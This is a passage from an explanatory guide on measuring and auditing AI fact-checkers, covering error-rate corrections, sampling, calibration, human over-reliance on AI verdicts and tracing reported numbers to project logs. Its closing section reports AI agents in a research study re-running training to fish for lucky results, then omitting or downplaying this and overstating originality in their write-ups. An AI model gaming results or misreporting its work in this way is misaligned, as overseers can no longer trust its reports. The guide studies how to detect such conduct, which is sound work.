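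The reviewers could get a slightly narrower interval without the checker. If they labelled a random 200 of the new claims and found 40 unsupported, the interval would be 20% plus or minus 5.5 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats human labels alone. A checker that is equally accurate on supported and unsupported claims must judge about 89% of each correctly if 20% of claims are unsupported, and about 97% if only 3% are. None of the seven judge models they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark.

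A third method combines the labels and the flags. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends caution with the Rogan–Gladen correction and finds that a method called PPI++ is more stable when the checker is weak. It starts with the share that people found unsupported in their sample and adds

λ × (share flagged among all claims − share flagged in the sample).

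If the checker flags 28% of the sample but only 25% of all the claims, the sample probably contains too many bad claims, so the estimate moves down. The weight λ depends on how closely the flags follow the labels, and would be about 0.6 in the example.

| Method, with 200 labelled claims | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human labels alone | 20% | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 20% | ±6.1 points |
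| PPI++ | 20% | ±4.1 points |

PPI++ is the best choice when people can label a random sample of the reports in question. The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful for later reports, because it allows for a change in the share of unsupported claims. If that share fell to 3%, the checker would flag 12.25% of the claims, and the formula would convert that to an estimate of 3%. But the interval would run from zero to about 9%, so the operator couldn't tell whether the new reports had almost no unsupported claims or only somewhat fewer than before.

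### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the checker's error rates stay the same, but they may change if the writer changes. Suppose a new writer also leaves 20% of its claims unsupported but makes subtler errors, so the checker detects only 65% of them. The checker then flags 21% of the claims, and the formula with the old detection rate gives an estimate of 14.7% unsupported. The new writer appears more accurate only because its errors are harder to detect. Training a writer against the checker could have the same effect.

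Fiedler found a severe case of this with biology exam questions. The difference d − f, called Youden's J, measures how well a judge separates right from wrong answers, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For one judge, Mistral Large, J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Reusing one model's error rates for the other gave a confident but wrong ranking of the two models. Because the correction divides by J, a low value magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J separately for each model before comparing them. For source checking, that means labelling a new sample for each writer.

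The formula also doesn't work if a checker flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a case, in which a judge monitored AI agents handling transactions. In another of the paper's examples, a judge that detects about one problem in five reports a problem rate of 10%, but the true rate would be 29% to 56%.

### How many claims to label

Reviewers might label 100 claims that the checker passed and find that all of them are supported. If 3% of all passed claims were unsupported, this would happen about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), so the result rules out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. If the checker had passed 2,250 claims, up to about 67 of them could still be unsupported. In general, finding no errors in n claims rules out rates above about 3/n at the same confidence, so lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 claims without an error.

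This assumes that the claims are independent. Claims from one report often share a source or a misunderstanding, so 100 claims from ten reports provide less information than 100 claims from 100 reports. If the correlation between errors in the same report is 0.1, ten claims from each of ten reports provide about as much information as 53 independent claims, and the limit rises from 3% to between 5% and 6%.

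The interval should allow for this too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimates how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. GPT-5.4 compared 65,704 pairs of comments, and the researchers measured its error rates on 164 pairs. To calculate the interval, they drew 82 papers at random from the original 82, allowing repeats, and applied the correction to the comments on those papers. They repeated this 10,000 times, varying the two error rates as well. An operator can resample whole reports in the same way.

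Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. That is optimistic for most purposes, because the corrected rate in their example is exactly zero and the interval cannot extend below zero. In the school example, 200 labels give an interval 12 points wide, and narrowing it to 10 would take about 320.

### Which errors matter

The detection rate gives every missed claim the same weight. It is 85% whether the six unsupported claims that the checker passed are all wrong publication dates, or five are wrong dates and the sixth is the claim that later lessons add 40 minutes of sleep. Only the claim about sleep would mislead a school deciding when to start lessons. A checker that caught that claim but missed ten wrong dates would be more useful, despite its lower detection rate of 75%.

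Reviewers should rate the importance of each claim while labelling it, before they see the checker's verdict. A simple test is whether a reader would act differently if the claim were false. Reviewers can then calculate the checker's detection rates separately for important and minor claims.

A random sample may contain too few important claims for this. If 300 of 3,000 claims are important, 200 random claims will include about 20 of them. The reviewers could instead label 100 of the 300 important claims and 100 of the other 2,700. Suppose they find 10 unsupported claims in the first group and 21 in the second. The unweighted total is 31 of 200, or 15.5%. Weighting each group by its real size gives

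0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 21% = 19.9%.

The margin of error for the overall rate grows from about 5.5 to 7 points, which seems reasonable in exchange for five times as much information about the claims that matter.

### Testing confidence scores

Many checkers give a confidence score with each verdict. The scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the checker is right, so that about 90% of the verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. The labelled sample can test this. Suppose the 200 verdicts, of which 178 are right, divide as follows:

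| Average confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.98 | 120 | 114 | 95% |
| 0.85 | 50 | 42 | 84% |
| 0.65 | 30 | 22 | 73% |

The checker is slightly overconfident when its confidence is high and underconfident when its confidence is low. A common summary measure, the *expected calibration error*, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence levels, weighted by the number of verdicts at each level. Here it is 0.033, which is small.

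A small gap doesn't make the scores useful, though. A checker that gave every verdict a confidence of 0.89 would be perfectly calibrated on this sample, but its scores couldn't show which verdicts to doubt. The six mistakes in the top row could also be the six unsupported claims that the checker passed, in which case reviewing every low-confidence verdict would find none of them, so the operator should examine flagged and passed claims separately.

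One way to get a confidence score is to run the checker many times on the same sentence. Jain and colleagues sampled their AI rater 50 times per sentence and used the share of valid answers that matched the most common one as the score. These scores were fairly well calibrated. The rater was right on 60.5% of the 280 sentences that scored 0.62 or less, compared with about 92% of the rest, so the scores are useful for deciding which sentences people should check. But a mistake that the model repeats in all 50 samples will still get a score of 1, and checking 300 claims this way takes 15,000 model calls.

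### When the human labels are wrong

All these calculations treat the human labels as correct, but people often miss unsupported claims. In the study by Jain and colleagues, using the majority rating for each sentence, from an average of 5.5 ratings, raised human accuracy only from 75.1% to 80.6%. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students labelled 200 claims as factual or not and agreed on 73%. One of them must have been wrong each time they disagreed, so their average error rate was at least 13.5%. A model that agreed with them 77% of the time could be more or less accurate than either student.

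An early example comes from Elicit, a company that makes AI tools for searching and summarising research. In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) used GPT-4 to compare sentences in AI-written summaries with the abstracts they cited. They then inspected about a hundred of its verdicts, and agreed with every "supported" verdict but with only 66% of the "unsupported" ones.

*Factored Verification*, Elicit's own account of the work, reports that people at first missed over half of the true errors and found them only after reading the model's reasoning. Some summaries slightly exaggerated a finding or implied a link between two separate results. When Elicit had asked non-expert contractors to judge academic claims, they agreed on only 38% of the unsupported ones.

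Suppose the reviewers in the school example miss half of the 40 unsupported claims, and their misses are unrelated to the checker's. They label 20 claims as unsupported, and the checker has flagged 17 of those, so its detection rate is still measured as 85%. But the checker also flagged 17 of the 20 claims the reviewers missed, and those flags now count as false alarms. The measured false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 18%, the share of flags judged correct falls from 68% to 34%, and the estimated error rate falls from 20% to 10%. If the reviewers instead miss exactly the six claims that the checker misses, its measured detection rate is 100%.

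Reviewers can reduce the first problem by labelling the claims without help, then using the checker's reasons and quoted passages to review every disagreement with it. This won't reveal errors that both missed, so they should also recheck a random sample of the claims where they and the checker agreed. Reviewers also need to know the subject. When Hwang and colleagues asked experts to reconsider their disagreements with a model about whether passages were relevant, those judging questions near their field adopted the model's answer more often than those judging questions they had written about their own research.

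George and Stuhlmüller corrected their results by multiplying the number of errors GPT-4 reported by two-thirds, the share of its flags they had found to be right. This assumes that GPT-4 missed no errors. If half of the hundred verdicts they inspected were "supported", and they found no mistakes among those 50, the error rate for such verdicts could still be about 6%. They also applied the same two-thirds to summaries from four models, although a flag is more likely to be right when the model that wrote the summary makes more errors.

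AI companies face the same difficulty when they use a model to grade another model's factual accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document on the model's safety tests, describes a grader with web access that looks for major and minor errors in answers to typical ChatGPT conversations. People who independently judged the claims the grader had extracted agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had.

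That fits Elicit's experience, but 75% agreement doesn't show how often the grader approves false claims or rejects true ones. If 10% of the claims were false, a grader that approved everything would agree with perfect labels 90% of the time. Checking only the disagreements also won't reveal errors that both the grader and the people missed. The card's separate count of major errors is more informative. One version of GPT-5 had a 26% lower rate of false claims than GPT-4o but 44% fewer answers with a major error.

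OpenAI's more recent cards report less about this. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describe tests of factual accuracy on conversations in which users had reported an error. The tests measured whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the reported one, but the sections on them don't compare the grader with people. The Astra card warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The tests also leave out conversations in which nobody noticed a mistake. Elsewhere, the GPT-5.6 card says that the model that judges fabricated facts has relatively low precision, meaning that many of its flags are wrong, but it gives no figure. It also describes fabricated facts as very rare, which increases the share of flags that are false alarms.

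Some researchers compare their grader with a second model instead. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 answers. This suggests that choosing one of these models over the other hardly affects the results, but comparing them can't reveal mistakes they share.

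## Dividing the work between the checker and human reviewers

A reviewer with 300 claims and a few hours can recheck only some of the checker's verdicts, so the operator has to decide which claims a person should judge and how much of the checker's work to show them. Showing too much can lead a reviewer to abandon a correct answer when the checker disagrees.

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who compared an AI rater with online workers, tested both decisions. They took 1,918 sentences from answers the Gemini chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and the majority label counted as correct. The checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for the task. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. Searching the open web is harder than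 reading a cited page, but the problem of dividing the work is the same.

### Sending the uncertain claims to people

Jain and colleagues accepted the checker's verdict if its confidence, measured by how often its repeated attempts agreed, was above 0.62. For the other 280 sentences, they used the majority verdict of online workers who had researched the sentences without help.

| Checker's confidence | Sentences | Checker right | Human majority right |
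|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The combination was right on 89.3% of the sentences, better than the checker or the workers alone. In general, sending a share q of the claims to people changes overall accuracy by

q(h − a),

where h is the people's accuracy on those claims and a is the checker's. Here the change is 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 percentage points. The formula also shows that people can be worse than the checker overall and still help, as long as they do better on the claims they receive.

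This small gain took a lot of work. The 280 sentences received an average of 5.5 ratings each, or about 1,500 in total. At the workers' average pace, that is about 60 hours of work for about 30 more correct verdicts.

Just over half of the checker's errors also never reached a human reviewer. Of the roughly 236 sentences it misjudged, about 125 were among the 1,638 whose verdicts the researchers accepted automatically. Even if reviewers had judged all 280 uncertain sentences correctly, overall accuracy would have risen only to 93.5%.

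### What to show the reviewer

Jain and colleagues then compared nine forms of help with no help, using a separate group of about 72 workers for each. Eight were selections from the checker's output, such as the search results alone or the verdict with its confidence score. The ninth was a short debate with an argument for each verdict. The table gives the average accuracy of individual workers, rather than of majority votes, on the 280 uncertain sentences.

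| What the workers saw | All 280 sentences | When the checker was right | When the checker was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. Workers who saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts did best when the checker was right and far worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so the overall improvement was not statistically significant. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. When workers saw only the verdict, their accuracy on the checker's mistakes fell, but the drop was just short of statistical significance, so showing the verdict alone isn't clearly safe either.

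Quotations with search results were the only help that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the checker was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. One likely reason is that a checker can find useful evidence and still misread it. A reviewer who reads the Northfield newsletter's sentence about what some parents had hoped may notice the word "hoped" even if the checker overlooked it.

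The other two displays without a single verdict did not significantly change accuracy compared with no help. Accuracy was 68.7% with search results without selected quotations and 64.9% with the debate.

The researchers warned workers in the instructions and in several places on the display that the checker made mistakes, but this didn't prevent over-reliance. In a further test, they offered to double the hourly pay of anyone who got at least 80% of their ratings right. Workers who saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on the items it got wrong than unaided workers with the same offer.

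Help didn't save time either. Every form of it made workers slower, and search results alone slowed them most.

### The effect of practice

To combine several ratings per sentence, Jain and colleagues repeated the quotation test with 264 workers. The workers' majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences, which raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. This is the study's best result, but workers from earlier rounds could take part again, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

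A later round suggests that practice mattered a lot. Unaided workers from the same pool now judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. The researchers again combined their majority verdicts on the 280 uncertain sentences with the checker's verdicts on the rest:

| What the workers saw | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---:|
| No help | 90.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 90.5% |
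| Everything, including verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A display that helps new reviewers can therefore become useless or harmful within a few rounds of work. An operator should occasionally give reviewers some claims without help and compare the results.

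### How far the DeepMind result carries

The exact figures are unlikely to hold for reviewers of research reports. The workers were not professional fact-checkers, and they judged one sentence at a time, mostly on general subjects. They also improved with practice, which suggests that experienced reviewers would gain less from the same help.

The researchers also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same labelled sentences on which they reported the improvement, so the reported improvement is probably slightly too large. The best thresholds in the later round were between 0.62 and 0.72, so the choice seems fairly stable for this checker. An operator with a different checker would need a labelled sample to find the right threshold.

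The age of the checker matters most, because Gemini 1.5 Pro is much weaker than the models of late 2026. If a newer checker were right on 80% of its least certain claims, sending the same share of claims to people who are right on 71.3% of them would lower overall accuracy by about 1.3 points. Consulting reviewers on uncertain claims would then help only if they were more accurate than these workers.

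Newer models still leave errors for people to find. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 check whether numbers in AI-written papers came from the experiments the papers named. It accepted 19 of the 53 claims that human annotators had judged untraceable.

### Convincing explanations

Showing verdicts with reasons also did harm in an earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than the DeepMind study's. The researchers gave 80 online workers 20 claims each, half of them false, from a collection written to fool readers. Different groups saw no evidence, ten Wikipedia passages, the model's explanation, or other combinations.

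| What the workers saw | All claims | When the explanation was right | When the explanation was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The claim alone | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| The model's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | not given | 87% | 43% |

Workers were almost equally accurate overall with the model's explanations and with the passages, and the explanations were faster to use, at 1.0 minute per claim compared with 2.5. But when the model's explanation was wrong, workers who had it did worse than workers who had only the claim.

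Adding the passages to the explanation did little to solve the problem. Workers spent 2.7 minutes per claim, so they apparently read the passages, but wrong explanations still misled them more often than not. Showing workers arguments for both sides raised accuracy to 56% where the single explanation had been wrong, but lowered it to 73% where it had been right. Workers who spotted a wrong explanation usually noticed that it contradicted itself. Explanations from a newer model probably contain fewer contradictions, which could make the remaining errors harder to spot.

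Many checking tools show their scores, verdicts and evidence all at once. The one by Boonsanong and colleagues, for example, colours each sentence red, orange or green by credibility score and lists the verdicts, reasons and quotations for the claims in it. This helps someone see how the tool reached its score. For independent review, the results above suggest hiding the colours and verdicts at first.

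The wording of an uncertain verdict matters too. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 40 political headlines to 2,159 Americans, some of whom also saw fact-checks by GPT-3.5. The model rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it also rejected four of the true ones and was unsure about another 13.

Overall, the model's fact-checks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks written by people did. Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 percentage points when the model labeled them false. Belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when its fact-check was uncertain. Readers may have taken the uncertainty as a sign that the headline could well be true. This is another reason for a source checker to state what is missing when it returns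 "not addressed".

*CANDY* (2025), a study of Chinese misinformation, is more encouraging. A model working alone judged 71% of claims from after 2023 correctly. People using the model reached 74% to 83%, depending on their education, and people who could also search the web reached 77% to 87%. Averages like these can hide over-reliance, as they did in the experiment by Si and colleagues. Still, the results suggest that people can improve on a model's verdicts when they can look at sources themselves.

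### Experts and independent judgments

One way to prevent over-reliance is to hide the AI's verdict from the reviewer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined an arrangement in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 human judgments from ten earlier datasets, including dermatologists' skin cancer diagnoses and judgments of the headlines from DeVerna and colleagues. In all ten, keeping the judgments separate was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. With one group of dermatologists, adding explanations to the advice did not improve accuracy, while keeping the judgments separate raised it by 3 points.

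The improvement came about because people were reluctant to change their minds. When the AI was right and a person disagreed, the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent second person agreed with the AI in 71% of such cases. So people can rely on an AI system too little as well as too much. In at least two of the datasets, participants answered before they saw the AI's answer, which may have made them more attached to their own.

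However, separate judgments did worse when the AI was wrong, by about 12 percentage points. People who saw wrong advice that contradicted their own judgment rejected it 80% of the time, while the independent second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. Berger and colleagues still found a net gain because the AI was right in 77% of cases, but the worse performance when it was wrong is a serious drawback for an overseer whose main purpose is to catch the checker's mistakes.

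The cost is also high, because at least one person has to judge every case. If p_h is a person's accuracy, p_a is the AI's and their errors are independent, the accuracy of this arrangement is

p_h p_a + p_h[p_h(1 − p_a) + (1 − p_h)p_a].

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers disagreements that the second person settles correctly. With the accuracies from the first DeepMind round, 75.1% and 87.7%, the result is 89.2%. This is almost the same as the 89.3% from sending only uncertain sentences to people, but it would take about 2,500 human judgments instead of 1,500. The advantage of the extra work is that a person also sees the claims on which the checker is confidently wrong, so separate judgments make most sense for a report's few most important claims.

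Experts can be wrong to overrule a checker. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news, expert evaluators agreed only moderately on whether claims were true (a score of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement). Fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. The AI judge was right, or the claim was ambiguous, in 60% of these cases. For example, one article said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

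This kind of detail is easy to miss in a claim that is broadly true, so reviewers should see the checker's reasons at some point. In the study by Huang and colleagues, specialists became much more accurate when they audited evidence from AI agents, which suggests that experts can use such material well. The difficulty is to show reviewers the checker's reasons without letting those reasons replace their own reading.

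### Whether readers open the citations

Every claim has a citation, but few readers seem to follow them, so an operator probably can't rely on readers to catch what the reviewers miss. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers replaced the real citations with random ones from other people's questions.

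Participants checked the citations in only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or about 10%. Even this overstates how carefully they read, because moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address counted as checking, whether or not they opened the page. The participants had little reason to care about the answers, so people with more at stake might check more often.

Citations increased people's trust in an answer, and five increased it no more than one did. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations increased trust, though less than real ones did. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations. People who checked citations gave lower trust ratings in general, but they may have checked because they already had doubts.

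Professional reviewers also leave most citations unchecked. In a survey reported in *GhostCite*, 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. For *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203 others in computing. The most common difficulties were lack of time, named by 88% of those surveyed, and trouble finding the exact passage, named by 63%. Only about 3–4% of the people invited completed the survey, and reviewers who care about citations were probably more likely to answer.

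The reviewers paid most attention to citations for a paper's methods and comparisons. They paid less to background citations, which some skipped if the surrounding argument seemed reasonable. That saves time but can let a familiar mistake spread. Fang and colleagues give the example of a short 1980 letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients treated with narcotics. Other papers have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients.

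When asked what tools they wanted, 35% of the reviewers mentioned help finding the supporting passage, and only 6% mentioned flags for weak or mismatched citations. Drug-development specialists in *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) also found AI-written summaries hard to check when nothing linked a statement to the passage behind it. Supporting passages were also the form of help that worked best in the DeepMind study.

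### A review procedure

These findings suggest the following way to divide the work on a report:

1. *Mark the important claims before running the checker.* A person should judge every claim that readers would act on, including those that seem obviously true.
2. *Accept a minor claim automatically only if different kinds of check agree.* For example, a program finds the quoted words in the source, and the checker repeatedly judges that they support the claim.
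3. *Send the remaining minor claims to people.* These include flagged claims, conflicting sources, incomplete checks and low-confidence verdicts.
4. *Show the evidence before the verdict.* The reviewer should see the report's original sentence, the cited passage with its surrounding text, and any passage that points the other way.
5. *Reveal the checker's verdict and reasons after the reviewer has recorded a judgment.* If the two disagree about an important claim, a second reviewer should judge it without seeing either answer.
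6. *Recheck a random sample of the minor claims that passed.* The sample should include claims on which the checker was completely confident.

The best evidence for the second step comes from Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who combined Claude Opus 5.5 with a rule-based program that traces numbers to an agent's files. On claims set aside for testing, Opus 5.5 accepted 102, of which 91 were traceable. The program also accepted 52 of those 102, of which 51 were traceable. But the two together accepted only 54% of the traceable claims, so a person would still need to check the rest. Matching a quotation is a weaker test than tracing a number to its experiment, so an operator shouldn't expect quotation matching to be as accurate without measuring it.

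Reviewers who receive only flagged claims know the checker's verdict before they start, which complicates the fourth step. In the DeepMind study, the uncertain sentences included some that the checker considered accurate and others that it considered inaccurate, so being asked to judge a sentence didn't reveal the checker's verdict. An operator can also hide the verdict by mixing the important claims and the random sample with the flagged claims.

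No experiment has tested the whole procedure. The fifth step is the least certain, because reviewers who have already committed to a judgment may ignore a correct objection. Requiring them to quote the words in the passage that answer the objection might help.

Take the report with 300 claims from the beginning, in which the checker flagged 51 and missed six unsupported ones. Suppose that 30 claims are important, six of them flagged, and that a reviewer needs four minutes for each claim:

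| Claims | Number | Judged by a person | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Important | 30 | 30 | 2 hours |
| Minor and flagged | 45 | 45 | 3 hours |
| Minor and passed | 225 | 15 | 1 hour |

The total is six hours, compared with 20 for checking everything. Second opinions and low-confidence claims that the checker passed would add to that time. A reviewer with only one hour could judge about 12 of the most important claims and three from the random sample. The operator could return the minor flagged claims to the writer, which would have to supply a better passage for each one, weaken it or remove it. Each new version would need another check, and the operator would limit the number of attempts.

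In some fields, a person may have to check every citation. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), a report on an automated fact-checker, the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit proposed such a rule in September 2026. It would require a person to verify the cited authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI before submission. A checker could still find the passages and suggest which to read first, but the operator couldn't accept any citation without human review.

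Rechecking 15 passed claims reveals little about a single report. If five of the 225 minor claims that passed are unsupported, the sample has about a 30% chance of including at least one. Over 20 similar reports, though, reviewers would recheck 300 passed claims and could expect to find six or seven unsupported ones. They could then look for what those claims have in common, such as a type of source the checker misreads, and have people check similar claims in future.

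## Checking original research that no published source can confirm

Checking a claim against sources requires a document that could contain the claim, and for original research there often isn't one. Suppose an AI agent uses a school district's attendance records to develop a program that predicts which pupils will be absent the next day. The agent reports that its program is 4 points more accurate than the standard method. Nobody else has run this experiment, so a search for a source will find nothing whether the claim is true or false.

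The checker can instead compare the report with the project's own records, such as its code, logs, data, tables and earlier drafts. *Paper Pilot* (2026), a system for writing scientific manuscripts, uses published literature to support claims about earlier work and project files to support claims about the manuscript's own results. *ScientistOne* (2026) specifies that a number should trace back to a recorded output, a description of a method to the code that implements it, and a conclusion to other claims that together imply it. With earlier drafts, the checker can also find numbers that changed between versions although nobody ran a new experiment.

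### Tracing a number to its run

For the claim about method A, the checker could work as follows:

1. *Complete the claim.* "Accuracy" here means the share of 500 test pupils whose attendance the program predicted correctly, and "points" means percentage points.
2. *Find the runs.* The log lists a run of method A with 409 correct predictions and a run of the standard method with 389.
3. *Recompute the number.* The two accuracies are 81.8% and 77.8%, so the difference is 4.0 points.
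4. *Confirm that the runs fit the description.* Both should use the same test pupils and the version of the code that the report describes.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that most unsupported numbers in agents' papers exist in the files but belong to a different run or measure, which is why the second and fourth steps matter. Their rule-based tracing program certified 85 numbers, and human annotators judged 78 of them traceable. The program couldn't certify most of the others, but the annotators could trace 57% of the uncertified numbers in one sample and 72% in another, so a number that a program fails to trace isn't necessarily wrong.

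Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, make tracing easier by requiring the writer to show where each number comes from. Next to every number, the writing agent leaves a "recipe", a few lines of code that calculate the value from the raw data. A program reruns the recipe after each edit and accepts a printed number v with d decimal places if

|r − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ,

where r is the recipe's unrounded result. "4 points" passes if the true difference is between 3.5 and 4.5, while "4.0 points" passes only between 3.95 and 4.05. The recipe must read data files that existed before the writing began, and it can't contain the printed number.

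To test this, Nguyen and Bagci had agents revise papers about real projects and sampled 300 of the numbers the agents had added or changed. People recomputed 122 of these by hand, including every number the recipe check had flagged, and found 16 errors.

| Check | Errors caught (of 16) | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Look for a matching stored value | 3 | 8 |
| Rerun the writer's recipe | 14 | 27 |
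| Claude Opus 5.5 audits the finished paper | 12 | 10 |
| Flag if either the recipe or Opus does | 16 | 31 |

Looking for stored values works badly because agents often calculate new results that no file contains. Rerunning the recipe catches most errors, but about two-thirds of its flags are false alarms. It missed two errors, both because the recipe calculated something slightly different from what the sentence described. In one case, the recipe counted 14 data series, but two were variants of others, so the correct number was 12. The same agent writes the sentence and the recipe, so one misunderstanding can affect both. A second model or a person should check that the recipe matches the sentence.

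The check also has to run automatically. Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors in 24 papers and asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to revise the papers. When the check was available but did not run automatically, about three errors per paper remained, as many as with no check. No errors remained if the check ran after every edit, even when Claude had instructions not to weaken the paper's main results.

### What the log of a run leaves out

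The 4-point improvement could match the log exactly and still be worthless, for at least three reasons.

*Discarded runs.* The agent may have run method A many times and reported the best result. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 25 runs will on average be about 4 points above the method's mean accuracy. A method no better than the standard one could therefore produce the claimed improvement by chance.

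*An unfair baseline.* The agent may have tried 50 settings for method A but only the default settings for the standard method. Some of the improvement would then come from the extra tuning.

The test of Method A would be flawed if the attendance records included whether the school had phoned a pupil's parents. The school phones only after an absence, so Method A could "predict" absences from information that nobody would have the day before.

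The discarded runs will appear in a complete log of the project, but not in a log of the reported run alone. A checker may be able to find the unfair baseline and the phone calls in the code and data, but has to recognise them as problems. Rasheed and colleagues note that run records document what a system did, not why its claim is correct.

More complete records do help. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two open systems that automate research. Both favoured reporting experiments with good test results, even when the training or validation results were weak. A language model checking for such flaws was right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, barely better than chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code.

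A checker that has all of a project's files still can't tell that something is missing unless it knows what should be there. Waks and Glocker (2026) argue this in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* with an example of two projects that have identical files, neither of which includes a particular test result. Only one project's approved plan required that test. A checker that sees only the files must treat the two projects alike, although the one that required the test is incomplete.

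Their experiment is consistent with their argument. They made a sound and a faulty version of eight sets of study files and showed each version separately to 18 commercial models. When the fault was a contradiction within the files, such as unequal computing budgets for the methods compared, 16 to 18 models flagged it. Only one model flagged a missing results file, and two flagged a missing description of how the data was divided. Eight examples are too few to estimate a detection rate. Many of the models that didn't flag a fault also declined to give a verdict, which was reasonable given the files they received.

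Waks and Glocker recommend listing the planned runs before the first one starts. If an agent plans 24 runs and reports 20, it has to account for the other four. For method A, the list should also fix the standard method's settings and the rule for choosing which result to report. The agent could still change its plan for a good reason, but the reviewer would see the change. This works only if the agent can't edit the approved plan or the record of what it ran.

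### Comparing the paper with its code

A report's description of a method can also be wrong. The report may say that both methods were trained on the same pupils' records, while the code removes pupils with incomplete records before training method A. *SciCoQA* (2026) defines a *paper–code discrepancy* as a meaningful conflict between the method a paper describes and the one its code carries out. The definition excludes ordinary programming bugs and minor details that papers usually omit. Discrepancies can be honest mistakes, such as when someone changes the code and forgets to update the paper.

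A check that starts from the paper's claims will miss steps that the paper never mentions, so *Dude* (2026) checks in both directions. One group of AI agents takes claims from the paper and looks for them in the code, and another takes notable steps from the code and looks for them in the paper. The second search could find the removed pupils even if the report never discusses them. A filter discards trivial steps, since any large program contains many that no paper needs to report.

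Code can match a paper even when the method is unsound. For example, if the report lists the phone calls among its data, the code will match it whether or not they should have been included.

### Two tests of AI-run research

Two recent studies gave AI agents whole research projects and examined what they produced. Both found serious problems, but of different kinds.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, summarise a study in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train language models after their initial training. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-designed method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

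GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after allowing for the extra time its method took. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score more likely by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both models also overstated how original their methods were.

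A check that only matched scores to the log could have passed these results, because the lucky runs did happen. Counting all the runs would have exposed the repeats. Showing that a method contributed little is harder, because someone has to understand the method and perhaps rerun the experiment without it.

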